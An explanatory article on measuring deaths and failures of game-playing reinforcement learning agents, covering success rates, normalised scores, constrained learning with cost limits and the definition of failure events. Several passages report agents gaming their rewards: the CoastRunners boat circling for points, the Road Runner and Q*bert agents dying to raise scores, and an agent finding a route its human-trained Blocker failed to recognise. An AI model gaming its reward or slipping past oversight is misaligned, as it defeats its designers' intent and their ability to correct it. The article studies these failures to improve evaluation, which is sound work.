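# Measuring deaths and other failures in game-playing reinforcement learning agents

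## How game-playing agents are trained and scored

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Video games have been a standard testing ground since the early 2010s because they run fast on a computer and have a built-in score. Researchers usually rank agents by that score or by the share of games the agents win, neither of which counts the deaths and crashes along the way. A more loosely defined group of measures, with no agreed name, does count them. Each of these measures is based on a failure event, which is a death, collision or other occurrence that the evaluator has declared unsafe.

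### The vocabulary, through one game

In a simple platform game, for example, a figure runs from left to right over pits and past enemies, picks up coins worth 10 points each, and earns 1,000 points for reaching a flag at the end of the level. The player has three lives and five minutes.

The state is everything that affects what can happen next: where the figure and the enemies are, how fast they move, and how many lives and seconds remain. At each step the agent observes some of this, often just the screen image, and picks an action, such as "jump". The game then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a number. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to pick an action based on what it observes. An episode is one run of play from a starting state to an ending. Here, an episode ends when the figure reaches the flag, loses its third life, or runs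 out of the five minutes.

The return is the sum of the rewards collected in an episode. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number a little below 1, so that the return becomes

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a 1,000-point flag 300 steps away adds only about 49 points to the current return. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return, which is the average return over many episodes.

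*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software researchers use to train agents on games for the Atari 2600 console. The reward is typically the change in score from one frame to the next. A death that doesn't change the score therefore yields a reward of zero rather than a penalty, and it lowers the return only by the points the agent can no longer collect.

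Six learning algorithms recur in the literature on game-playing agents:

- DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate, from the screen, how much future reward each action will bring, and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate.
- Rainbow is DQN with six later improvements built into one algorithm.
- IQN (implicit quantile network) estimates the whole spread of returns that an action might lead to, where DQN estimates only the average.
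- Ape-X has many copies of the agent play at once and feed their experience to a single learner, which replays the most surprising moments most often.
- A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) also runs many copies in parallel, but each copy updates a shared network that both picks actions and estimates how well play is going.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) shifts the policy towards actions that turned out better than expected, and caps how far the policy can move in one update.

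In their ordinary form all six maximise return and have no separate record of failures.

Where an episode ends affects both what the agent learns and how many deaths there are to count. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, point out that the original DQN, Rainbow and IQN experiments ended each training episode at the first lost life but tested the agent until the game was over. An agent trained this way learns that no further reward follows a death, which can help it learn to stay alive. They consider this unfair to agents trained without that information and recommend ending episodes at game over in both training and testing. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) follows that practice.

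Time limits also affect scores and death counts. Bellemare and colleagues stopped play after 18,000 frames, or five minutes, partly because a few games might otherwise never end. In Tennis, for example, an agent can delay its serve indefinitely. Later work often allowed thirty minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues note that in easy games such as Atlantis, where a good agent never dies, the score grows roughly in line with the time allowed, so the longer limit gives about six times the score for the same play. Time limits also hide deaths, because an agent that would have first died in the sixth minute has no recorded deaths under a five-minute limit.

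### Success rate and game score

The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal, whatever happens on the way. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Packer, Gao and colleagues chose it over average reward for a set of simulated control tasks, which meant defining a goal for each one. In CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps, the goal was to keep it up for at least 195. For two simulated walking robots, the goal was to cover 20 metres.

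The argument for measuring success by distance is that the result does not depend on how someone wrote the reward function. Two versions of the same robot task may reward movement differently, and a heavier robot spends more energy and so earns a different reward for the same walk, but 20 metres counts the same in every case. The success rate does depend on the test conditions. PPO with a simple network succeeded in 85.54% of episodes with Hopper, a one-legged robot, when training and testing used the same fixed body and friction. The rate was 39.68% when both varied over a range, and 10.36% in conditions unlike those of training.

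In the platform game, recording only whether an agent succeeded doesn't show how often it died. An agent that falls into two pits and reaches the flag on its last life gets the same result as one that never fell. The measure also counts it as a failure when an agent runs out of time one step from the flag without ever dying.

Many games have no flag, only points, and points do not carry over from one game to another. In the 2012 experiments the best learning agent averaged 44 in Boxing and 3,365 in Zaxxon, and nobody could infer from this that it played Zaxxon better. A plain average over games would mostly reflect the ones that hand out points by the thousand. Bellemare and colleagues therefore rescaled each score by a range for that game:

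(score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Choosing the range for normalising scores was difficult. Dividing by the random-play score failed in Freeway, where random play earns almost nothing, so learned scores of 10 to 20 became thousands. Using the best and worst scores among the competing algorithms kept every result between 0 and 1, but an agent could then get a perfect 1.0 in Venture while playing far below human level. Adding human scores to the range was also considered, but this raised doubts because people often play without trying to maximise points and bring knowledge that a general-purpose program lacks.

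Human scores won out anyway. The 2015 *Nature* paper on DQN set random play at 0% and a professional games tester at 100%, a formula that Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reproduces:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the random and human reference scores still in use. For Breakout they are 1.7 (random) and 30.5 (human), so an agent that scores 16.1 is at 50%, halfway from the random score to the human score. For Seaquest they are 68.4 and 42,054.7. A gain of 28.8 points in Breakout therefore counts as much as a gain of nearly 42,000 in Seaquest.

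The result depends heavily on which human sets the 100% mark. The 2012 experiments also recorded a beginner, who averaged 156 in Seaquest, compared with 108 for random play. That year's best learning agent scored 665, which is roughly 1,160% when measured against the beginner but 1.4% against the professional tester. (Playing conditions differed between the two studies, so the comparison is rough.) Toromanoff and colleagues used a still higher reference, human world records. On the usual scale, the median world record is about 4,400%, compared with about 200% for the published Rainbow agent. With the records as the 100% mark, Rainbow's median falls to 4.2%. It fell further, to 2.61%, when they retrained the agent without the life signal, with all 18 joystick actions available and with some random repetition of actions. Because they made all three changes together, and mostly with one training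 run per game, the drop cannot be attributed to the life signal alone.

The formula remains standard, though some recent papers summarise the results more carefully. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results so that one extreme game cannot dominate the total, together with 95% confidence intervals. This makes the score a steadier measure of points but adds no information about deaths, and two agents with the same normalised score may have lost very different numbers of lives. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) also scores agents on the main goals in each game's manual, since an agent may collect reward in ways no person playing the game would think of.

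### Reward and cost

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each death, say 50 points, but nobody knows in advance how large the penalty should be. Suppose a trail of coins worth 200 points runs along a ledge where the agent falls to its death half the time. If the agent collects the coins either way and has lives to spare, the expected penalty is 25 points, so taking the ledge still gains it 175 points on average. With a very large penalty, the agent may never leave the start of the level.

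Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make this argument in general form: no one can look up the penalty that corresponds to a desired level of safety before running the training. They propose to keep two signals apart. Reward measures progress at the task. Cost counts or weighs failure events, and in the simplest version it is 1 at any step where something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. The designer then chooses a limit d and asks for the policy π that solves

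maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where R(π) is the expected return and C(π) the expected total cost of an episode. The formal name for a task with such costs and limits is a constrained Markov decision process. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that accompanied the paper, explains the difference with a self-driving car that pays a fine for every collision. Ordinary training fixes the fine and accepts whatever collision rate results. Constrained training fixes the acceptable collision rate and keeps adjusting the fine until the car meets it.

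In the platform game, with a cost of 1 per lost life, d = 0.1 allows an average of one death per ten episodes. So an agent that loses all three lives in one episode out of thirty, and none in the others, meets the limit exactly.

The *CRAX* paper (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of simulated robot tasks, describes a bound on expected cumulative cost as the most widely adopted approach in the field. It calls a policy safe when its average cost per episode stays below 25, so a "safe" policy can still have things go wrong. Other constraints are stricter about bad episodes. Ray and colleagues mention limits on the probability that an episode's cost passes some level, on the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes, and limits that apply in every state. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that the expected-cost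 form is popular because it has the same mathematical structure as expected return, so algorithms can treat the two alike.

Designers who separate cost from reward must still decide what the cost should count. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a badly designed cost function can produce an unsafe agent, just as a badly designed reward can, but they argue that a prohibition such as "do not strike a human" should carry over from task to task better than a reward does.

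### Failures in training and failures of the finished agent

An agent that learns by trial and error will die many times before it plays well. These deaths matter little in a game, where they only use some computing time. But a robot that learns on a factory floor can injure someone on its first day, and its later good behaviour does not undo the injury.

Ray and colleagues therefore measure the finished agent and the training run separately. For the finished agent, they report the average return and average total cost per episode at the end of training. For the training run, they report the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs divided by the total number of steps. If an agent loses 20,000 lives over 10 million steps of training, its cost rate is 0.002, or an average of two deaths per episode if episodes last 1,000 steps. By the end of training, the same agent might die only once in a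 hundred episodes. They concede that a run whose costs fluctuate widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and that a very long run can dilute high costs at the start.

Atari studies do not always separate training from evaluation. Bellemare and colleagues trained each agent for 5,000 episodes, then switched learning off and scored it over 500 more. Toromanoff and colleagues instead recommend averaging over 100 consecutive training episodes, to stop researchers from reporting only the best policy they found. That is a sensible guard against inflated scores, but deaths counted this way come from a policy that is still changing and often still makes random moves to explore.

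### No standard failure metric

No measure of failure is as widely accepted as the human-normalised score is for points. Ray and colleagues wrote in 2019 that researchers had no universally agreed way to compare methods for safe exploration, and papers from 2026 still use different measures. Tomilin and colleagues present the final policy's reward and cost first and report violations during training separately. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) calls expected reward and cost the typical metrics, but says it is generally unclear how much extra cost a gain in reward can justify. It also counts the goals reached safely.

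Papers can use the same name for different measures. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses "violation rate" for the share of training episodes that break the safety limit. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects on instruction, uses it for the share of evaluation runs in which the robot violates its assigned safety condition.

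The choice of metric can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose agent A loses one life in 30 of 100 episodes, and agent B loses all three lives in 12 of 100. If any lost life counts as a violation, B has the lower violation rate, 12% against 30%. But A has the lower average cost, 0.30 lives per episode against 0.36, and the smaller average violation, one life against three. All three measures are accurate, and which one should determine the ranking depends on whether each further death makes a bad episode worse.

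*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey of robots that push, grip and assemble, advises against relying on a single reward or cost figure. It recommends measuring at least task success, constraint violations, their severity and efficiency, along with how much the results vary when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

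## How a high score can go with frequent deaths

A game-playing agent can score well and still die often, for four reasons. Evaluators record success only at the end of an episode. Most games take no points away for a lost life. An average over many episodes can stay high even when a few go badly wrong. And in some games an agent earns more points by dying than by staying alive.

### Spare lives and the success rate

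The running example is the platform game from the previous section, still with three lives but with a limit of 1,000 steps instead of five minutes. Three new agents play 100 episodes each. Agent A runs fast and takes risks, agent B is slow and careful, and agent C stands still.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the flag, no death | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Reached the flag, one death | 30 | 10 | 0 |
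| Reached the flag, two deaths | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Lost all three lives | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran out of time, no death | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Success rate | 90% | 80% | 0% |
| Total deaths | 120 | 10 | 0 |
| Total steps | 40,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |

Agent A ranks first by success rate, although it died 120 times and Agent B died only 10 times. A delivery robot that bumps into two people on its way to the right door also counts as successful by this measure. Ranking agents by deaths alone doesn't work either, because Agent C has the best safety record of the three but is useless.

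A's lead over B comes entirely from the spare lives. A reached the flag on its first life in 30 episodes, and B in 70. If the game allowed only one life and both agents played as before, B would lead by 70% to 30%. The game's designers chose the number of lives to entertain human players, and here that number determines which agent ranks higher.

Suppose an agent dies before the flag with probability q on each life, independently of what happened on the others, and always has time to use all three lives. It fails only if it dies three times, so

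success rate = 1 − q³

average deaths per episode = q + q² + q³

With q = 0.5, the agent dies on half its attempts, yet its success rate is 87.5%. With q = 0.1, the success rate is 99.9% and the agent dies about 11 times in 100 episodes. With q = 0.01, it dies about once in 100 episodes, but the success rate is less than a tenth of a percentage point higher, a difference too small for any ordinary test to detect. The success rate is therefore least informative about deaths among good agents, which are the agents people are most likely to want to compare.

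### Lost lives cost no points

Deaths are also hard to detect from the game score, because they usually leave it unchanged. The discounted return used in training does reflect part of the loss, because a death delays later rewards. Suppose a flag is worth 1,000 points and is 100 steps away, and a death sets the character back by 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the flag adds about 366 points to the return before the death and about 299 after it, a loss of about 67 points. The published score is undiscounted, so the flag adds 1,000 points to it either way.

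*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of learning systems that surprised their makers, retells an extreme example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race, but they earn points from targets along the course. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues trained an agent that circled indefinitely in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It caught fire, hit other boats and drove the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players. The success rate would have revealed this agent's failure, since it never finished the race, but not agent A's.

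Training can also get stuck on a mediocre strategy that includes a fast death. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained Atari agents with an evolution strategy. In each round, they made 798 copies of a neural network with small random changes, let each copy play one episode, and averaged the 50 that scored highest into the next network. In the submarine game Seaquest, most runs produced an agent that dives to the bottom and shoots left and right until it runs out of oxygen. It dies quickly, but it scores so much better than random play that small changes to the network rarely improve its score.

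The original DQN experiments discouraged deaths without a penalty, by ending each training episode at the first lost life. Researchers have since disagreed about this practice. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) calls it essential to DQN's published results and finds it reasonable, because human players know that losing a life is bad and it is hard to imagine a case where doing so would be the best move. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) recommends ending episodes only when the game is over, to keep game-specific knowledge out of the training, though it acknowledges that agents then often struggle to learn what a lost life means. According to *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for such experiments, ending episodes at a lost life helps in some of the simpler games but hurts in others, because the agent cannot learn what really follows a death. In Breakout, for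 example, the bricks it has broken stay broken in the next life.

*Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses this technique for fights in the action game Hollow Knight. The agent gets +1 for each hit on the enemy, and when the enemy hits the agent, the algorithm treats the episode as over, although the game continues. The paper reports better performance than with earlier reward schemes, especially against harder opponents. Both this method and DQN's rest on the assumption that an agent can expect further reward if it stays alive.

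### Good averages with bad episodes in them

Two agents could both average 990 points over 100 episodes. One could score 990 in every episode, while the other scores 1,000 in 99 episodes and 0 in the remaining one, where it falls into the first pit three times.

Something similar happened in Q*bert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. One evolved network found a bug that, after the first level, made the platforms blink and the score climb to nearly a million. But it failed to trigger the bug in 22 of 30 test games and scored low in those games. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report a mean of 263,242 for their best Q*bert run, with a spread of ± 433,050. They do not say outright that this is the network with the bug, but the figures are consistent with that, since eight games at a million and 22 at zero would average about 267,000 with a standard deviation of about 442,000.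 Probably no single game ended near the mean. Their best Breakout agent was also unreliable, scoring heavily in some games and quickly losing others with only a few points, depending on how the game started.

Those failures to score lower the average, but other failures have no effect on the score. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) studied such failures in Pong. It defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle coming close to the bottom of the screen, which ordinary Pong neither rewards nor punishes. For about the first four hours of training, a person watched the game, blocked every catastrophic action and penalized the agent for trying it. A second neural network, the Blocker, learned to imitate these decisions and then took over from the person.

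The agent mastered Pong without a catastrophe because the Blocker stopped every attempt. It still attempted 0.012 catastrophes per episode, or about one every 80 games. Saunders and colleagues attribute these attempts to forgetting. Once the agent rarely met the penalty, further training gradually overwrote what the agent had learned about it, until the agent tried the forbidden action again. The probability that its network assigned to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. When the researchers switched learning off, the rate of attempts fell to 0.003 per episode. When they also made the agent always take its most probable action, they saw none.

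A comparison agent received the same kind of penalty but had no Blocker to stop it after the person stopped watching. Although the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a game, its catastrophes settled at a low rate above zero. One catastrophe in 80 games is easy to miss in a test of 30 or 100 episodes, and Pong's score would not reflect it.

### When dying earns more points

So far the deaths have been by-products of play that the score fails to penalise. In some games dying raises the score. Suppose level 1 of a game is worth 1,000 points. After a death the current level starts again, and the agent keeps its points. Level 2 is hard, and the agent earns 200 points there on each life before it dies. With three lives it could play in two ways:

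- Advance to level 2 at once: 1,000 + 3 × 200 = 1,600 points.
- Die twice at the end of level 1, then advance: 3 × 1,000 + 200 = 3,200 points.

Both games contain three deaths, so counting deaths does not distinguish them. Leaving discounting aside, a fixed penalty for each death does not help either. At 50 points per death, the totals become 1,450 and 3,050, still 1,600 apart. An evaluator can distinguish the games by recording the level of each death, which shows three on level 2 in one game and two on level 1 in the other. A penalty on level 1 deaths alone would remove the incentive to die there if it exceeded 800 points, since each replay gains 1,000 points and gives up 200.

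The incentive also disappears once the agent can earn more than 1,000 points per life on level 2, because it then does best to advance immediately. This kind of exploit therefore tends to trap agents that are still weak at the later parts of a game, and it keeps them from practicing those parts.

### Road Runner and Q*bert

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player runs from the Coyote and earns points by eating birdseed and knocking the Coyote out. An agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of level 1, where it earns more than on level 2. Saunders and colleagues call this the Score Exploit and note that earlier researchers had seen it. They add that no human player would get stuck in it.

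The researchers counted any death on level 1 as a catastrophe and tried to prevent it with the same method as in Pong. Without an overseer, the agent died 0.005 times per frame, or once every 200 frames. Their first Blocker kept deaths rare for 16 million frames. The agent then began to die in a new way, by running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. The screen looks different when the figure is up there, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to recognise the danger. The death rate with this Blocker averaged 0.002 per frame. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames they had used to train it, and the retrained version reduced the rate to 0.0001, or one death in 10,000 frames.

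Comparing death rate with reward can also help distinguish deaths that earn points from those that are mistakes. Before the agent discovered the new exploit, its death rate had jumped a few times and its reward fell each time, so those deaths were ordinary failures. If deaths and score rise together, the agent may well be earning points by dying.

In Q*bert, one of the agents that Chrabaszcz and colleagues evolved gains points by dying repeatedly. It collects some points at the start and then stops trying to complete the level. It waits until an enemy is right next to it and jumps off the platform, and the enemy follows and dies too. The agent loses a life, but the points for the enemy are enough to earn it an extra one, so it can repeat the cycle indefinitely.

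Calculating deaths from the lives left at the end would miss almost all of them in such a game, because each extra life replaces the one just lost. The time limit, 25,000 steps in these experiments, is the only limit on the number of deaths, however many lives the agent starts with. To get a correct count, the evaluator has to log every death as it happens.

Both games are counterexamples to the view in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* that losing a life is hardly ever the best move. They also show a tradeoff in choosing where training episodes end. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let episodes run past the first death so that their agents could learn strategies spanning several lives, which is how this strategy arose. Ending each training episode at the first death would have removed most of the incentive to die in both games, because points earned afterwards would no longer have counted.

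### Lava in Crafter

A recent example is the agent that Naderi, Akherati and Chen trained with PPO on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft (*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, 2026). The agent gets 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements in an episode, such as collecting wood or finding a diamond. It also gets 0.1 points for each unit of health it gains and loses 0.1 for each unit it loses. It has at most nine units, which drain away when it runs out of food, water or energy. An agent that starves to death from full health therefore loses 0.9 points, while one that walks into lava ends the episode immediately with no penalty.

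After 10 billion steps of training, the agent did very well by the usual measure, completing 20 of the 22 achievements in more than 90% of episodes. But in a test of 10,000 episodes, 69.0% ended with the agent dying in lava. The share was 78.0% in episodes where the agent had already found a diamond and 64.2% in the others.

Counting deaths would have revealed none of this, because the cause of death stands out rather than the number. Only five of the 10,000 episodes reached the time limit, so almost every game ended in a death, and any agent with a similar record would average about one death per episode.

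The rewards made lava attractive. An agent that has completed most achievements has little reward left to gain. It can still gain some by recovering health, but only after losing health, and discounting makes the later gain worth less than the earlier loss. If it loses a unit of health now and regains it 20 steps later, the discounted sum is −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁰, or about −0.018. Naderi and colleagues looked at the situations just before the agent entered the lava. In 99.2% of them, its food, water or energy had fallen to two or less, so it would soon start to lose health. It still had full health in 57.2%, and in 71.84% its network predicted that continuing would bring negative reward.

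Naderi and colleagues describe the agent as depressed, but the reward arithmetic can explain its behavior without that description. Some of the deaths may also have been accidents, since the predicted reward was not negative in more than a quarter of cases. Better evidence comes from a second agent, which they trained with a penalty of 2 points for every death, including deaths in lava. This agent did not end its episodes this way, and it did considerably better on the two hardest achievements, finding a diamond and eating a ripe plant. The size of the improvement is uncertain because they trained only one agent with the penalty and one without, both from the same random seed.

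A uniform penalty had no effect in the level-replay example but worked here, even though death is nearly unavoidable in both. One likely reason is discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 2-point penalty counts in full if the agent walks into lava now, but counts as only about 0.1 points if it dies 300 steps later. The agent therefore benefits from delaying death, even if it can't avoid it.

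### Death as a state with reward 0

Nobody at Crafter's design stage had to decide that death by lava should be worth 0. That value comes from the way the algorithms handle the end of an episode. To learn how good an action is, the agent usually adds the reward r it has just received to its discounted estimate V of everything that will follow from the next state:

r + γV(next state)

If the episode has ended, there is no next state, so the algorithm uses the reward r alone and treats everything after death as worth exactly 0. Whether that is better or worse than surviving depends on the rewards the agent would have received had it lived.

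Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version of this. They worked with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate, although no computer could run AIXI itself. Its predictions have an odd feature, which is that the probabilities of everything it might observe next can add up to less than 1. Suppose it gives one observation a probability of 0.6 and the only other one 0.3. Martin and colleagues read the missing 0.1 as the probability that there will be no next observation because the agent has died. In general

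probability of death = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of all possible next observations)

They then constructed a second environment in which the missing probability leads to a death state. This state is absorbing (the agent can never leave it) and gives a reward of 0 at every step. They proved that any policy has the same expected return in both environments. The second environment adds a term to the expected return for each way of being dead at a later step, but these terms are all zero because the reward in the death state is 0.

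Two further theorems apply to an agent that knows its environment and has at least one action whose value isn't zero. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards are between 0 and 1, and the best when they are between −1 and 0.

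Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that reading the missing probability in AIXI's predictions as total ignorance about what comes next is just as natural as reading it as the chance of death, and can lead to different values. Their objection matters less for video games, where the program signals each death and the algorithm sets the value of what follows to 0.

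Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step, a penalty designers often use to encourage speed. The goal is worth 100 points and lies 200 steps away. Reaching it earns −200 + 100 = −100 points, while dying at once earns 0, so the agent scores higher by jumping into the nearest pit. Adding a constant to the reward for every step can change which behaviour earns the most points. The table ignores discounting and assumes a limit of 1,000 steps and a single life.

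| Reward per step | Die at once | Reach the goal in 200 steps | Stand still until time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −100 | −1,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| +1 | 0 | 300 | 1,000 |

At −1 per step the best policy is to die, at 0 it is to reach the goal, and at +1 it is to stand still like agent C. In a task that never ends, adding a constant would not change the order of the policies, because every policy would collect it at every step. In a game, an agent that dies or finishes stops collecting it. Martin and colleagues point out that the problem comes from keeping the reward for death fixed at 0. If designers model death as an explicit state and shift its reward along with all the others, the order of the policies stays the same.

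A reward can accidentally encourage an agent to end the game. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) describes a method that adds a fear signal to the reward so that an agent will keep away from danger. In one version the signal was always slightly negative, which penalized the agent for staying alive. This made it optimal to end the game and shortened the episodes.

The opposite happens when there is plenty of reward ahead. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) concerns agents that learn under an expert who can trigger an emergency stop. In one experiment the stop carried no penalty, but the algorithm treated it as the end of the episode. The agent learned to avoid stops above all else, and its success rate collapsed. The paper's solution, known as truncation, is to keep the estimate V(next state) in the calculation after a stop, so that the stop no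 longer counts as a death worth 0.

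## Deciding which events count as failures

To count failures, an evaluator needs a program that recognises them in every frame of play. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2021) defines 43 safety properties for about 30 Atari games. A safety property is a condition that should hold in every state of play, such as "the player loses no life". Each property has a labelling function, which is code that marks each state as safe or unsafe. A run violates the property if it contains any unsafe state, so losing one life counts the same as losing three.

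A labelling function could in principle read everything it needs from the console's 128 bytes of memory. But the researchers found it too hard to work out what the bytes mean, even for simple properties, so they used the life counter, the reward and the screen image instead.

### Three ways to detect a failure

The simplest labelling function compares the life counter with its previous value and marks the state as unsafe if the number has dropped. The same few lines of code work in every game with a life counter, but not in games without lives, such as Boxing. They detect all deaths but do not distinguish between causes.

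The counter can also be misleading. If the agent loses a life and earns a bonus life between two readings, the number stays the same and the function misses the death. According to a comment in the source code of Stable-Baselines3, a library of ready-made learning algorithms, the counter in Q*bert sometimes stays at zero for a while. The library detects a lost life only when the counter drops to a number above zero, and relies on the game-over signal for the last one. That works for training, but an evaluator who copied the condition to count deaths would miss the last death in every game, which is a third of the deaths in a game with three lives.

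Other failures can be detected from changes in the score. In Boxing, the opponent knocks the agent out by landing 100 hits, and the agent loses points only when it is hit. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore add up only the negative rewards and mark the state as unsafe when the total reaches −100. The final score would not be enough, because an agent finishes on −20 whether it lands 60 hits and takes 80 or lands none and takes 20.

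This method misses failures that don't lower the score. The evaluator also needs the raw score from every frame, because using the learning algorithm's rewards can cause miscounts. Agents usually act once every four frames and receive the sum of the rewards from those frames, so a hit landed and a hit taken in the same four frames cancel out. Many training programs also reduce each reward to +1, 0 or −1, so two hits can be counted as one.

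Image processing can identify failures that the other two methods cannot distinguish. In the shooting game Assault, the player loses a life if the gun overheats from too much firing. The life counter drops just as it does when an enemy kills the player, but overheating is much easier to avoid than death in general. Giacobbe and colleagues detect overheating from a purple bar at the lower right of the screen, which shows how hot the gun is. For such properties, their code checks for particular colours in particular places or tracks moving objects.

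They report that this method takes by far the most work and is the most prone to mistakes. One likely source of error is how Atari games draw graphics. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* explains that a game could show an object only on every other frame, because 1970s television screens kept glowing long enough to hide the gap. A detector that checks a single frame may therefore miss an enemy.

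Reading the game's memory directly is practical when someone can find the right values. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024), which presents an improved version of the Rainbow algorithm, also trained agents on three Nintendo Wii games. Its programs read the console's memory to calculate rewards and decide when to end an episode.

### Shallow and minimal properties

Some properties are much harder to satisfy than others. Giacobbe and colleagues call a property shallow if, at some point in the 10 frames before any unsafe state, some strategy would still have kept the agent safe. Ten frames is a sixth of a second, or two to three decisions for an agent that acts every four frames.

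Overheating in Assault is a shallow failure, because the agent can always prevent it by not firing, even in the last frame before it happens. Stepping out of bounds in the basketball game Double Dunk is also shallow, because the agent can avoid it by moving the other way a few frames earlier. Avoiding these failures doesn't require planning far ahead, so it is reasonable to expect a competent agent to avoid both.

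A property is minimal if an agent must satisfy it to score at least 10% of the human reference level. The example is hitting at least one pin in Bowling, which is not a shallow property because the throw that causes a miss happens hundreds of frames before the miss. The example fits the definition of minimal only loosely. A single unsafe state counts as a violation, so an agent that misses all the pins once and then bowls well has violated the property, even though it may score far more than 10% of the human level.

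The list includes "never lose a life" for every game where it applies. This requirement is harsh in games that have no final level and continue until the player has lost every life. In those games, an agent can satisfy the property only by reaching the time limit, which was five minutes in these tests, without dying.

The list also includes "Score a strike every time", which marks any failure to bowl a strike as unsafe. This is doubtful as a safety property because missing a strike only lowers the score, which the evaluator already records. Even the human reference score for Bowling, which *Beyond The Rainbow* lists as 160, is far below the score for a game of all strikes. The more properties like this a list contains, the more its safety results repeat the score.

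Giacobbe and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of properties is highly subjective, but they believe a highly reliable agent should always satisfy all of them. All the agents they tested violated 24 of the 43 properties. That number depends partly on how many of the properties require near-perfect play.

### When a lost life ends the episode

A terminal failure, such as walking into lava in Crafter, ends the episode, so each episode can have at most one. Play continues after a non-terminal failure. Losing the first of three lives is normally non-terminal, but researchers can treat it as terminal during training.

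*Beyond The Rainbow* distinguishes two ways to treat a lost life as the end of an episode during training. The first is to restart the game after every lost life, so the agent only practises what it can reach on its first life. The second, which the paper calls "life information", is to let the game continue but record the lost life in the training data as the end of an episode. The agent still sees the later parts of the game, but the algorithm learns from each death as if no reward could follow it.

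The choice of which events count as failures can greatly affect an agent's scores. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* compared DQN agents trained with and without treating the loss of a life as a terminal state. In Breakout, the agent trained with terminal life losses improved much faster at first. The other agent reached a similar average score about halfway through training, but its scores varied much more. In Seaquest, a more complex game, the agent trained with terminal life losses did significantly better throughout.

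*Beyond The Rainbow* gives more recent figures for five games. Each agent trained on 200 million frames, and the scores are averages over three runs.

| Game | Without life information | With life information |
|---|---|---|
| Battle Zone | 168,340 | 445,827 |
| Double Dunk | 23 | 23 |
| Name This Game | 27,917 | 28,834 |
| Phoenix | 427,481 | 589,662 |
| Q*bert | 42,927 | 130,348 |

The interquartile mean of the human-normalised scores rises from 7.74 to 12.18, where 1 is the human level. The paper concludes that results with life information cannot be compared with results without it. Neither comparison reports deaths, so the higher scores do not show that the agents died less often.

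One explanation for the effect is that the signal gives the agent a lot of information about how to play. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) notes that in some games, such as Breakout, an agent can get a high score from an artificial reward of 1 for every step it stays alive and 0 when it dies. To keep this information out, the study hid the ends of episodes from its agents, which earned reward for encountering things they could not predict. Death is then an ordinary event, which the agent avoids only if what follows is predictable and so earns little reward.

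According to *Observe and Look Further* (2018), ending episodes when a life is lost makes agents averse to risk. Its agents trained until game over because the human expert whose play they learned from had also continued after losing a life. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) hid both lost lives and game endings from its Atari agents. When a program replaced the human judges, its feedback penalized the end of an episode in every game except Pong, and the agent had to learn the penalty from that feedback.

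*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) recommends ending episodes only at game over, and *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) supports this recommendation. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) follows it in its main experiments but separately reports results with episodes that end when the agent loses a life.

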